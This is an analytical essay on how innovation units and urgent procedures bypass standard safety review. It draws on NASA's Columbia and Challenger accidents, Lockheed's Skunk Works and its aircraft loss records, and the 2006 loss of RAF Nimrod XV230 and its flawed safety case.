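# Innovation units that bypass standard review, and what happens to safety assurance

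## Standard review and the ways around it

Organisations that build aircraft, reactors, spacecraft or large software systems rarely let the builders decide when a design is ready. They require design reviews, tests, signatures from specialists and a formal decision to proceed. An organisation's standard review is the set of checks it normally requires before a design, product or change may go ahead. These checks take time, and people in a hurry look for ways around them. Often the organisation provides one by setting up a small team, a special office or a fast procedure with permission to skip steps. A bypass is any arrangement, authorised or not, that lets work go ahead without some or all of the standard review. Armed forces, space agencies and software companies have used bypasses for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models,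 have used them more recently.

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that give people justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. A product that skipped its review may be safe, but it lacks this assurance unless the people running the bypass supply it by other means, which they do only sometimes.

### What reviewers are for

A reviewer's main job is to find faults. Designers share assumptions with their close colleagues, so an outsider is more likely to ask about something the whole team has stopped noticing.

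They also require evidence to be written down, so that other people can check it. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers briefed managers with a slide whose title said that test data indicated "conservatism". The most important fact, the engineers' estimate that the foam was 640 times the size of the pieces in the tests, was at the very bottom. The managers saw no danger. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry and all seven crew died. A full written report might also have made that number hard to notice, but a reviewer with the report in hand could have found it.

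The most developed form of such paperwork is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. During Columbia's last flight, managers instead left engineers to prove there was a danger, and turned down their request for pictures of the wing that might have proved it.

Every design carries some risk even after safeguards are added, and someone has to decide that this residual risk is worth accepting. US military rules require a more senior person to accept a larger risk. Under the Pentagon's 2013 instruction, a programme manager could accept a low or medium safety risk, while a high one went to the service's acquisition executive. The military's system safety standard, as quoted by AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, also requires a representative of the users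 to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The people who will fly or drive the equipment therefore have a say, and a document names who accepted the risk. A bypass can remove this sign-off while leaving the risk in place, and whoever bears it may not know.

### Why independence matters, and what review costs

Independent review is review by people who do not answer to the managers responsible for delivering the work. Before the Columbia accident, NASA had many safety reviewers but little independent review. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, the head of the shuttle safety division was also the shuttle programme's safety manager and ran a pre-launch safety assessment for headquarters, and so assessed his or her own work. The programme also paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, and arrangements like these can fail even when everyone involved is honest.

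The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. According to Spaceflight Now, this authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The investigators had a working example in the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that independently verifies US Air Force rockets before launch. They put the failure rate at 2.9 percent for Air Force launches and 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Independent review probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because military and commercial launches also differ in other ways.

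Review also takes a lot of time. *Acquisition Reform* (2015), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed the managers of 24 US weapons programmes. The programmes had spent an average of over two years and 5,600 staff days completing the documents for their latest milestone decision, the formal approval to enter the next stage. A document could pass through as many as 56 organisations at eight levels, and these reviews took up about half the time. Most of the managers thought the reviews added high value to only 10 percent of the documents.

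Those opinions come from the people under review, so they should be treated with some scepticism. Nearly every manager who sits through a check that catches one lethal flaw in twenty years will see it as wasted time. But 56 organisations is a lot, and the delay also harms people, because soldiers who wait two extra years for better armour are less well protected in the meantime.

Adding reviewers can make a review worse. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that advises the US government, described on its acquisition blog how a programme manager starts by defending a plan but ends up accepting almost any change that will get it approved. Senior officials spend little time on the plan because they know several more layers will review it after them.

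### Six ways around

The most complete bypass is an exemption by charter, in which a unit's founding terms free it from the usual checks. In the 1950s the US Air Force gave General Bernard Schriever's missile office a set of rules called the Gillette Procedures. Clare (2026) recounts in *Delegate to Innovate* that these rules cut out numerous officials between Schriever and the top of the Defense Department, including his own boss. Kelly Johnson's rules for the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive aircraft shop, are a similar kind of exemption.

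A waiver is much narrower than that. It is formal permission not to meet a particular requirement in a particular case. Waivers accumulate, and by 2003 NASA had 3,233 in force for shuttle items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than a third of them had gone unreviewed for ten years.

An urgent procedure is a shorter official route for needs judged too pressing for the normal one. The Pentagon has several such procedures for purchasing. In *Innovation Adoption for All*, Work, Brown and Lord (2024), who are former senior Pentagon officials, argue that users should be able to accept "good enough" equipment during operational testing, with certification following in phases.

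Delegated approval keeps the check but moves it down the hierarchy, closer to the people doing the work. In 2017 the Pentagon handed authority over seven of nine major space programmes to the Air Force. MITRE's *Delegate Decision Authorities* (2019) projects an average saving of 24 months per programme. The projection does not cover what the higher-level reviewers would have found.

Teams can also avoid review by changing what they call their work. If the rules apply to "software releases", a team can call its change a "configuration" update; if they apply to "products", it can call the work "experimental". Three months before Columbia's last launch, NASA managers had to classify an incident from an earlier flight in which foam came off the tank and hit a booster. They classed it as an "action" instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly" they had always used for that kind of foam loss.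 The action was not due until after the next launch.

Finally, some people go around the rules. William McLean's team at the US Navy's China Lake weapons station built the Sidewinder heat-seeking missile, partly in unpaid overtime, although the station had been told not to develop a guided air-to-air missile. Clare rightly tells the story as a triumph. But McLean broke a rule about who could develop such a weapon. Whether anyone tested it properly is a separate question, and stories about heroic rule-breaking tend to confuse the two.

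The same bypass can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another, so the name of the form settles very little. These questions get further:

1. Which check did people skip?
2. Who authorised it?
3. What replaced the check?
4. Did the exemption end, and how?
5. Would the skipped check have caught the failure?

Schriever's office shows why it matters what replaces standard review. The Air Force removed layers of approval, but Schriever brought in an engineering company, Ramo-Wooldridge, for technical direction and planned a second missile, the Titan, in case the first failed. An office that removes its reviewers without replacing them is not doing what Schriever did.

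The hardest thing to establish is whether the skipped check would have caught the failure, because the check never took place. The most influential study of an accident at NASA gives good reason not to assume that it would have.

### When the review takes place and fails anyway

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The weak point was the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers under pressure from NASA. On that evidence, the accident looks like a plain case of managers ignoring the rules.

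The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to write about rule violations at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), but found that the apparent violations were, as she told Times Higher Education, "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". The presidential commission that investigated the accident had misread them.

Vaughan found a pattern at NASA that she called the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarizes it as people gradually redefining as normal what they would once have called deviant. In outline, when a booster came back from a flight with signs of trouble at a joint, engineers and managers formally acknowledged a possible danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and flew again. The next time, they compared what they saw with what they had accepted the time before rather than with the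 original standard. Between 1977 and 1986, their idea of acceptable behaviour in the joint drifted from conservative to very risky. The shuttle kept coming home, so the repairs seemed to work. Poor communication between the layers of the agency, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", made it harder for anyone to see how far the standard had moved.

The shuttle's O-rings went through review repeatedly, which makes it harder to blame accidents on skipped reviews. If a special shuttle office had been exempt from those reviews, investigators would surely have blamed the exemption, and they would have been wrong, or at least would have lacked good reason for that conclusion.

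Bypasses may still be harmful, because they seem open to the same drift, in which an exemption that ends well becomes the precedent for the next one and each success makes the missing check look less necessary. This is a natural extension of Vaughan's argument, though she studied an organisation that followed its own procedures.

### The case for getting the reviewers out of the way

Reformers of military purchasing see nearly the opposite problem in large, heavily supervised organisations. Clare, a retired US Navy captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, thinks the Pentagon's problem is that nobody is in charge. Dozens of officials each control a piece of any new weapon, and each sensibly avoids risk to his or her own piece. The result is delay, rising cost and weapons that fall short of their specifications. On this view, adding more diffuse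 oversight causes more failure.

Clare wants the secretary of defense to take authority back from those officials and give it to one named leader, with a deadline of about five years so that the leader is still in charge when the results come in. The models are Schriever, whose Atlas missiles were on alert five years after he took over the programme, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had the nuclear submarine Nautilus at sea by January 1955, less than six years after the Navy issued a formal requirement for one. The cautionary example is the MBT70, an American-German tank project of the 1960s that Congress cancelled in 1970. It had the personal backing of the secretary of defense, joint design teams and cumbersome oversight.

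The mechanism is believable, but the evidence is weaker because Clare mostly picks famous successes and then looks for what they had in common. Schriever later took charge of all major Air Force purchasing, including the C-5A transport plane, which became a public scandal over its costs and maintenance problems. Clare acknowledges this but blames the lack of anything like the Gillette Procedures, along with Schriever's divided attention. If both success with an exemption and failure without one count as evidence for exemptions, it's hard to say what would count against them.

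The Gillette Procedures were meant to put one person in charge, but General Thomas Power, the superior they bypassed, complained at the time that he was still responsible for the outcome of a programme he could no longer control.

The argument for separate innovation units is similar. Polsinelli (2020), in *Organizing for Innovation*, draws on organisation theory to argue that a large organisation needs two structures, one for routine work and one for disruptive new technology. Bureaucracy is good at routine work, but its strict standards can stifle new technology. The new unit therefore needs insulation from bureaucratic processes, along with senior backing, a clear vision and a plan for handing over what it makes. Her historical cases are the Skunk Works and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These are again two of the most celebrated successes, and insulated units that produced nothing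 are rarely studied.

Work and colleagues report that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, had developed 80 prototypes and got 52 of them into use. They concede that such units are too small to change the whole department. Clare is harsher, and argues that the new offices blur responsibility further because they sit alongside the old authorities without replacing them. The Pentagon's directory of innovation organisations has 294 entries.

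Work and colleagues point out that when an innovation unit hands over a prototype, the part of the organisation that receives it takes on the risks of using it. These include any risks the unit never measured.

Oddly, the reformers and the accident investigators both admire Naval Reactors, Rickover's organisation. Rickover avoided the Navy's layers of approval by holding posts in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at once, and Naval Reactors is Clare's best example of concentrated authority. The Columbia investigators held it up as a model of safety because it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. They praised it for encouraging minority opinions and for keeping authority over technical requirements separate from the people who worry about cost and schedule.

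Both descriptions are fair, because Rickover got rid of management approvals but was fanatical about technical checks. He had the first reactor built to shipboard dimensions inside a mock-up hull, with Navy sailors operating it, and developed two different cooling systems in case one failed. Reformers mostly complain about management approvals, while accident investigators mostly want technical checks.

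Clare and the Columbia board disagree about whether the person who must deliver on time should also be allowed to waive technical requirements. Clare would trust a leader with that power if the leader has to live with the consequences. The board wanted someone else to hold it, however good the leader. Rickover set both the reactor's technical standards and his own target date, so his example gives neither side strong support.

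## Lockheed's Skunk Works

At Lockheed, Kelly Johnson had the same two powers as Rickover, deciding both how good an aircraft had to be and the date by which it had to fly. His shop, the Skunk Works, built the U-2 spy plane, the SR-71 Blackbird and the first stealth aircraft with small teams and very little paperwork. People often cite it when arguing that talented engineers should be left alone, but its crash record is less well known.

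### A tent in Burbank

In June 1943 US Army air officers, worried about German jets, asked Lockheed for a jet fighter. Johnson took 23 engineers and 103 mechanics from other projects and put them in a rented circus tent in Burbank, California, because the factory had no space left. They built the prototype, the XP-80, in 143 days. According to Lockheed Martin's own account, *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, the formal contract arrived four months after work began, and starting projects on a handshake became common practice.

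Lockheed puts the deadline at 150 days. *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, a memoir by Rich, who later ran the unit, gives 90 days, but its account a paragraph later implies 180. Many Skunk Works stories come from people who worked there and were proud of it, so the accident files are a useful check on them.

Secrecy and the bypass of standard review removed most of the people who would normally have asked Johnson to justify a design decision on the U-2. The Air Force had turned his design down, and in November 1954 President Eisenhower gave the project to the CIA, whose director could spend money without vouchers. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, had his own staff for contracts, finance and security. The CIA gave Lockheed performance specifications, which set out what the aircraft had to do, instead of the Air Force's more rigid technical ones. *The Central Intelligence Agency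 and Overhead Reconnaissance*, the CIA's official history (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), describes construction and testing as the "exclusive province of Lockheed".

### Johnson's 14 rules

Johnson set down his methods in 14 rules, listed in FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*. He wanted the programme manager to have practically complete control and to report to a division president or higher. He also wanted few people on the project, a similarly small office on the customer's side, daily contact between the two, and very limited access for outsiders.

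Kelly Johnson asked for as few reports as possible but insisted that people record important work thoroughly. On the U-2, the engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line. When the mechanics found a problem, the engineers gathered them around the drafting table, pencilled the change onto the drawing and usually had a fix within hours.

Johnson also recommended that every specification include a section listing the important military requirements that the aircraft would knowingly not meet, with the reasons. These exceptions are effectively waivers, but the builder lists them in one place, where the customer can read them before signing. NASA's shuttle waivers, by contrast, had accumulated over the years, many of them unreviewed. Listing the exceptions is probably the easiest of Johnson's rules to copy.

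Kelly Johnson wanted suppliers to do more of the basic inspection themselves and others to repeat less of it. The Air Force and Navy had already approved the inspection system he had in mind. But a supplier can only check properly if it knows what matters. The A-12, the CIA's much faster successor to the U-2 and the ancestor of the SR-71, needed a lot of high-quality titanium, and up to 80 percent of the early deliveries were rejected. Quality control in titanium milling was still immature, but Pedlow and Welzenbach report that the supply problems ended only in 1961, when officials at the titanium company learned what the programme was for. The rejections show that somebody was still checking the deliveries, and secrecy seems to have made the supplier's own checks worse.

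Another rule gave the contractor the right to flight-test its own aircraft in the early stages. This let the contractor assess its own work, but the results of a test flight are hard to misrepresent. On 4 August 1955, a test flight of the first U-2 settled a disagreement between Johnson and his test pilot, Tony LeVier, without a review board. Johnson told LeVier to land on the front wheels, but LeVier thought the plane would bounce. It bounced on five attempts, with Johnson radioing instructions from a chase plane. LeVier then landed it his own way, rear wheels first, ten minutes before a thunderstorm flooded the runway.

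Over the next few weeks Lockheed's pilots tested how the aircraft stalled, took it to its maximum stress limit, and climbed in stages to its design altitude of 65,600 feet. Two weeks after they reached that height, the engine cut out twice in one flight. The project kept having engine failures like these until a better engine became available in sufficient numbers in spring 1956.

### Who could stop the work

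Johnson could stop a project, and sometimes did. Rich recalls that Johnson handed development contracts back to the Defense Department when early work convinced him that the aircraft would not be effective, and that he wanted to hear about mistakes immediately. Bissell, who controlled the money, could also stop a project. In January 1960 he was upset to learn that the A-12 would fly lower than he had promised Eisenhower, because of changes made to hide it from radar. Johnson offered to cut 1,000 pounds of weight and add 2,000 pounds of fuel, and Bissell authorised 12 aircraft by the end of the month. This was much faster than sending a document to 56 organisations for review. But Johnson wrote in his log that the project had "no performance margins left". Neither man was an independent reviewer, because both badly wanted the aircraft.

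Outsiders did check some of the work. In July 1959 a committee of scientists under Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, rejected designs from Lockheed and its rival Convair. A panel from the Defense Department, the Air Force and the CIA then chose Lockheed's revised design, but required the company to prove that it could make the aircraft hard to see on radar. The CIA gave Lockheed only a four-month contract at first. A separate company, EG&G, ran the radar tests.

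A U-2 unit went through a standard Air Force readiness inspection in April 1956. Colonel William Yancey, who led the observers, had also supervised the pilots' training, so he was partly evaluating his own work. On the last day of the exercise, a U-2 lost engine power near the Mississippi and reached New Mexico after gliding more than 300 miles. Yancey still reported that the unit was ready.

Most of this outside attention went to whether the aircraft could do its job. The designers had to weigh the pilot's safety against other demands. Early U-2s had no ejection seat. Johnson left the A-12's cockpit uninsulated to save weight, so the pilot depended on a cooled suit in what was effectively a moderately hot oven.

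### The losses

Lockheed built 55 original U-2s between 1955 and 1959, according to Dragon Lady Today's *A Quick History*. Morris's *U-2 Procurement and Losses* (1966), a list that an Air Force officer at the CIA circulated, shows that 35 of them had been lost by July 1966. Soviet, Cuban and Chinese defences accounted for about six of those losses.

Of the 32 SR-71s built, 12 were lost. The Aviationist's *A Look at the Dozen SR-71 Blackbird Losses* (2025) confirms this often-cited figure and attributes all 12 losses to accidents. The Nevada Aerospace Hall of Fame lists the losses of the SR-71's close relatives.

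| Aircraft | Built | Destroyed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, original models, to July 1966 | 55 | 35 | 64% |
| A-12 | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| M-21 (drone carrier based on the A-12) | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| YF-12 (interceptor based on the A-12) | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| SR-71 | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| Have Blue (stealth demonstrator) | 2 | 2 | 100% |

These shares make aircraft with long careers look worse than they were, so losses per flight hour are more informative. The Hall of Fame's figures for individual A-12s add up to about 4,800 hours, so five losses is a rate of roughly 100 per 100,000 hours.

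Lockheed's *Aircraft Accident Summary* (1958, revised April 1962) lists 25 major U-2 accidents, 18 of which destroyed the aircraft. It excludes Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which a Soviet missile brought down in 1960. The rate fell from about 40 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in March 1959 to between 14 and 20 by 1962. Lockheed compared the U-2 with Air Force jet fighters and the B-58 bomber, matching them by years in service. The U-2's rate was far below the Air Force average for the first two years and stayed lower after that.

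Matching by years in service is fair, because crews and engineers are still learning about a new aircraft. But Johnson himself approved the report. He also called the U-2 a much simpler aircraft than the fighters, which should have made a lower rate easier to achieve. Still, jets that went through the Air Force's normal process crashed at least as often, so it's hard to blame the U-2's early record on bypassing that process. The A-12's rate was at least five times the U-2's 1962 rate, but there is no good comparison for it because no ordinary fighter cruised at three times the speed of sound.

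Only one of the 12 SR-71 accidents was fatal, according to National Security Journal's *2731 MPH Fact*. It killed Jim Zwayer, a Lockheed flight-test officer. The U-2 was deadlier, and Pedlow and Welzenbach describe three fatal crashes in 1956 alone. The U-2 programme's worst accident was in November 1955, when a military transport crashed on its way to the secret test site and killed all 14 people aboard. The project had set up these flights so that Lockheed's workers could commute without arousing curiosity.

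Both Have Blue prototypes crashed too. They had flown 36 and 52 times and had met the programme's test objectives, according to *1 Dec 1977*, a short history by Scofield, a retired Air Force general. The first hit the ground hard in May 1978 and jammed its landing gear. Its pilot, Bill Park, ejected and was badly hurt. The second crashed in July 1979 after a hydraulic failure, according to MiGFlug's *Have Blue*. The details are uncertain. Most published accounts of the first crash are wrong, according to The War Zone's *Test Pilot Recounts Flying Both Have Blue and Tacit Blue*, which draws on the recollections of the second prototype's pilot. *Skunk Works* (Rich and Janos, 1994) opens with a Have Blue test in August 1979, a month after the second prototype crashed.

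### Whether ordinary review would have helped

Accidents had destroyed 18 U-2s by 1962. Lockheed counted 13 of them as lost in training, including two on the pilot's first U-2 flight. The Air Force's U-2 base at Laughlin, Texas, lost two aircraft on 28 June 1957. One pilot probably had oxygen trouble. The other was buzzing a town, and a design review would not have prevented that accident.

A two-seat trainer might have prevented some of the others. Lockheed had offered one during the original contract talks, but new pilots had to wait almost 15 years to train in one. Until then, instructors taught students on the ground and then talked to them by radio during flights. A reviewer whose only job was pilot safety might well have pressed harder for the trainer.

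The high-altitude crashes are better evidence for ordinary inspection. Lockheed suspected a lack of oxygen in all of the first five. In one, the engine failed, the cockpit lost pressure, and pinholes in a valve kept the pilot's faceplate from holding pressure. In another, a fitting leaked. After Lockheed improved the oxygen system in 1958, it blamed the system for only one more accident in nearly four years. Routine inspection can find pinholes and leaks. But Johnson wanted to reduce duplicate inspection, not end inspection. The pinholes may also have developed in use, so nobody can say whether a second inspector would have found them.

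Ejection seats helped less than one might expect. Three pilots died in five high-altitude losses without the seats, and three died in six with them. Of the three who died with seats, one was unconscious, the canopy probably blocked another, and a lap belt that failed to release trapped the third. More thorough testing of the seat might have exposed the canopy and belt problems.

Outside review might also have prevented the first A-12 crash, in May 1963. According to Peter Merlin's *Blackbird Losses*, water froze in the probe that fed the airspeed instruments, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots had known about that hazard for decades, and an outsider with a checklist might have asked about it. However, icing also affects aircraft that have passed every review.

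### Whether the model transfers

Johnson spent years trying to get others to adopt his rules. "Very seldom has the formula been followed", he complained, in a remark that opens the essay *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*. The essay argues that competitors found it hard to keep their teams small and resist bureaucracy. This may be true, but it's also a convenient explanation, because anyone can say that a failed copy wasn't close enough to the original.

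The Skunk Works did not always repeat its success, even with Johnson still in charge. It delivered the U-2 under budget, but the A-12's costs rose to more than double the original estimate of $96.6 million.

The U-2 is a better test because two organisations flew it. The CIA gave its pilots stricter physical and mental examinations than the Air Force did, and Pedlow and Welzenbach credit this with the CIA's much lower accident rate. Their account is the agency's official history, so it may favour the agency, and Lockheed noted that the constant training of new pilots also kept the overall accident rate up. But if they are even partly right, much of the safety came from careful pilot selection, which Johnson's rules don't cover.

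Johnson's staff were also unusual. He hand-picked the first team, and Rich says many people later turned down promotions elsewhere in Lockheed to stay with him. Assembling a staff like that would take an organisation much longer than adopting the 14 rules.

Most of the people who took the physical risk had volunteered for it. The CIA's pilots resigned from the Air Force to join, for high salaries. At maximum altitude, only six knots separated the speed at which the aircraft would stall from the speed at which it would shake apart. SR-71 pilots had to be among the Air Force's best and passed the same medical examinations as astronauts, according to Airman Magazine's *Airframe*. The customer could also tolerate heavy losses because the fleets were so small and the mission so valuable. The Air Force could count Have Blue as a success even though both aircraft were destroyed, because they had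 already shown that stealth worked. An airline would struggle to justify losing 38 percent of its fleet on similar grounds.

Secrecy protected the unit's reputation as well as its aircraft. The CIA did not release Lockheed's accident summary until 2017, almost six decades after the first version. For most of that time, outsiders could admire the aircraft without knowing how many had crashed, and engineers elsewhere could not learn from the crashes.

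The CIA's chief historian, Kenneth McDonald, wrote in his foreword to the official history that the reconnaissance programme offers "no tidy model for imitation". Lockheed Martin still runs the Skunk Works and says it still uses Johnson's rules. But Lockheed Martin's *Product Quality and Safety* now requires every business segment to have an independent quality assurance function that reports to the segment's senior executive.

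## The RAF Nimrod: an urgent wartime modification

The Skunk Works routinely bypassed standard review. Armed forces more often use an urgent procedure, which is supposed to rush one piece of equipment into service for one emergency and then end. Britain calls the needs that justify it urgent operational requirements. In April 1982, at the start of the Falklands War, the Ministry of Defence wanted the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, to be able to refuel in the air, and it had that capability within 18 days. The Royal Air Force (RAF) was still refuelling its Nimrods in the air long after the war. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire just after refuelling over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

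RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War* calls the refuelling plumbing a factor in the loss, and it probably was. But in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's independent inquiry, traced the loss to problems from before and after the 18-day wartime modification. He blamed two older design flaws, a permanent version of the refuelling equipment that the manufacturer fitted in peacetime, and a safety case that should have caught all three.

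### Eighteen days in 1982

The nearest airfield to the Falklands that Britain could use was on Ascension Island, in the middle of the Atlantic. A Nimrod could normally fly for nine hours, which kept it within 1,700 nautical miles of Ascension, but the fighting was about twice that far away. Wing Commander Derek Straw, who flew there as a Nimrod navigator, recalls these limits in *Journal 30 Seminar The Falklands Campaign*.

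On 13 April the ministry asked how quickly industry could install and prove a refuelling system. According to Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, a Nimrod with a refuelling probe flew two weeks later. The manufacturer's deputy chief test pilot flew it with a co-pilot from Boscombe Down, the military's aircraft test centre. The next day the crew connected with a Victor tanker in flight, while engineers tested the fuel transfer on the ground. On 30 April the Nimrod took on fuel in the air and the system was cleared for use. The RAF Museum gives 30 April as the date of the first test flight, so the two museums may be counting different flights. The RAF had no spare parts, so engineers scavenged museums and scrapyards. Some went to an American air base in civilian clothes and took plumbing from a Vulcan bomber recently donated to the base.

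The ministry authorised the bypass, and a short set of trials replaced the normal process. The trials tested whether the aircraft handled well with the probe, whether it could connect to a tanker and whether fuel would flow. These were sensible first tests, but working out where fuel would go if a tank overflowed requires tracing the possible leaks through every compartment and checking what else is in there.

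The RAF handled many other wartime modifications in the same way. It made at least 60 modifications to more than ten types of aircraft, according to a history of the campaign on the website of the Old Cranwellians, former cadets of the RAF's officer college. Formal procedures were too slow, so the RAF widely used "Special Trial Fits", which solved the immediate problem but left long-term engineering support for later. The history acknowledges that "inevitably, corners were cut and lower safety standards accepted".

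The rapid modification had real military value. Straw reports that the first Nimrod able to refuel in the air arrived in early May and could operate within sight of the Falklands. Engine oil limited sorties to 24 hours. One long flight needed at least nine Victor tankers, and Straw doubts that the pilots' training was fully mature, given how often Victor crews told them to back off. But Argentine aircraft were attacking British ships at the time, and a thorough, year-long review would have delayed the equipment until long after the war.

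The crews reportedly accepted at least one risk knowingly. In Old Cranwellians' *AFTERNOON DISCUSSION PERIOD*, a retired senior officer, Sir Freddie Sowrey, repeats a story that the refuelling hose blocked an escape hatch. A wing commander who captained a Nimrod had to persuade the other crews to accept this drawback, and they did. The story is second-hand, but if it's true, the people who bore the risk had a say, as American rules on serious risks require. But they could not agree to a fuel hazard that nobody had described to them, and their wartime consent could hardly cover a crew flying 24 years later.

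### How the temporary fit became permanent

British Aerospace, the Nimrod's manufacturer by then, fitted a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. This formally ended the bypass by making refuelling part of the aircraft's ordinary design. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, lists the permanent modification, but not the 1982 fit, among three design flaws that played a crucial part in the accident.

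The distinction is important for judging bypasses. In 1982 the engineers had 18 days and were working to support a war. By 1989 they had seven years of experience with refuelling Nimrods and faced no comparable emergency, yet the hazard was still missed.

Flight tests in the mid-1980s had already identified the risk of fuel venting from a tank and reaching a hot pipe, FlightGlobal reported. British Aerospace was testing the Nimrod AEW3, an airborne radar version that the government later cancelled. After the accident, the RAF confirmed that nobody had taken corrective action on the MR2, the patrol version to which XV230 belonged, and called this "particularly disturbing".

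The AEW3 tests are the best evidence on whether the checks skipped in 1982 would have caught the problem. The AEW3 was closely related to the MR2, and its longer test programme found the problem, so a longer programme on the MR2 might well have found it too. But no one fixed the MR2 in response to the AEW3 finding. Even if the 1982 trials had lasted months and found the same hazard, the RAF would still have needed someone with the authority and the interest to act on it.

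Making the equipment permanent may even have hidden the danger. Engineers have reason to distrust a temporary wartime fit, especially one with parts from a scrapyard. Once it is a standard part of the design, they are more likely to assume somebody has already checked it.

### Six minutes over Afghanistan

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On its last flight it took 22,000 pounds of fuel from a TriStar tanker. BATTLESPACE Updates' *PARLIAMENTARY QUESTIONS* (2007) reprints the timeline that the defence secretary, Des Browne, gave Parliament, based on the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. About 90 seconds after refuelling, at 11:11:33 GMT, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another compartment almost at the same time. Smoke entered the cabin and the aircraft lost pressure. The crew began their emergency drills immediately,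 sent a mayday call at 11:14:10 and turned towards Kandahar airfield. A Harrier pilot saw flames from the right wing root and the rear fuselage, and at 11:17:39 reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

The board had to work without most of the wreckage. Troops guarded the site overnight but withdrew the next morning as security deteriorated, and local people probably carried most of the aircraft away. Investigators had photographs, the accident data recorder and a badly damaged tape of the crew's conversations. From these and expert analysis, they reconstructed the most likely sequence:

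1. As refuelling drew to a close, fuel escaped, either because a pressure-relief device let the main tank overflow or because a coupling between fuel pipes leaked.
2. The fuel ran backwards, inside the aircraft or along its outer skin, and collected in the No. 7 tank dry bay on the right-hand side. A dry bay is a compartment next to a fuel tank that should contain no loose fuel.
3. A duct ran through that bay, carrying air from the engines at around 400°C. Insulation covered the duct, but there was probably a gap where two types of insulation met, and the fuel reached hot metal.
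4. The fire burned through the pressure hull and probably began to weaken the right wing. The hydraulic systems probably failed near the end.

The bay had no automatic fire suppression and the crew could not reach it. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that they had "no chance of controlling the fire". They did not know at first how bad it was, because the aircraft lacked adequate equipment for reporting fires.

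Haddon-Cave agreed with the board about the duct. Using evidence the board did not have, he judged that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking coupling. He thought it much less likely that the duct itself had failed and damaged a coupling. The coroner came to a different view of the fuel source, which Haddon-Cave rejected as contrary to the evidence.

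The dispute affects how much blame the refuelling equipment deserves. Three changes, spread over two decades, brought the ingredients of the fire together.

| Date | Change | Company | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Cross-feed duct, carrying hot air between engines | Hawker Siddeley | A source of ignition close to fuel |
| About 1979 | Supplementary conditioning pack, an extra cooling unit fed from the duct | British Aerospace | More hot ducting, including the most probable point of ignition |
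| About 1989 | Permanent air-to-air refuelling | British Aerospace | The most likely source of the fuel |

If a coupling leaked, the older design could have caused a fire without the refuelling modification. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's Nimrod project team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", according to Army Technology. If the tank overflowed, as Haddon-Cave thought, the fuel came from the modification, but the heat still came from the pipe, which had been there since before the Falklands War.

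This makes the hazard easy to miss in a quick review or a longer one. The danger came from combining the new refuelling system with a duct that another company had installed 13 years before the urgent fit. A reviewer could inspect every new pipe and valve and find them all in good order, so a useful review also had to cover parts of the aircraft that nobody was proposing to change.

### The safety case of 2001 to 2005

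The Nimrod's safety case gave the ministry another chance to examine the whole aircraft. Work on it began in 2001, and regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The case was retrospective, so its writers had to argue that an aircraft already in service for three decades was acceptably safe. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

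The division of labour looked sound, since it roughly followed the textbook arrangement of a builder, a customer and an outside checker. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, in which it was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team, as the customer, carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

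BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards, including the duct fire (H73), were in both groups. The duct fire had an entry in the analysis, but nobody had properly assessed it. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and, Haddon-Cave found, deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully. It had handed management of the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. It signed off the work and then rated H73 "Tolerable". After the crash, the RAF's board of inquiry criticised an "overly optimistic" rating of the danger from fuel and hot air systems sharing the bay.

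QinetiQ signed off too, without having read any of the BAE Systems reports, and it had sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. QinetiQ had not designed the aircraft and did not have to deliver it, but this independence added very little assurance because QinetiQ had not read the reports.

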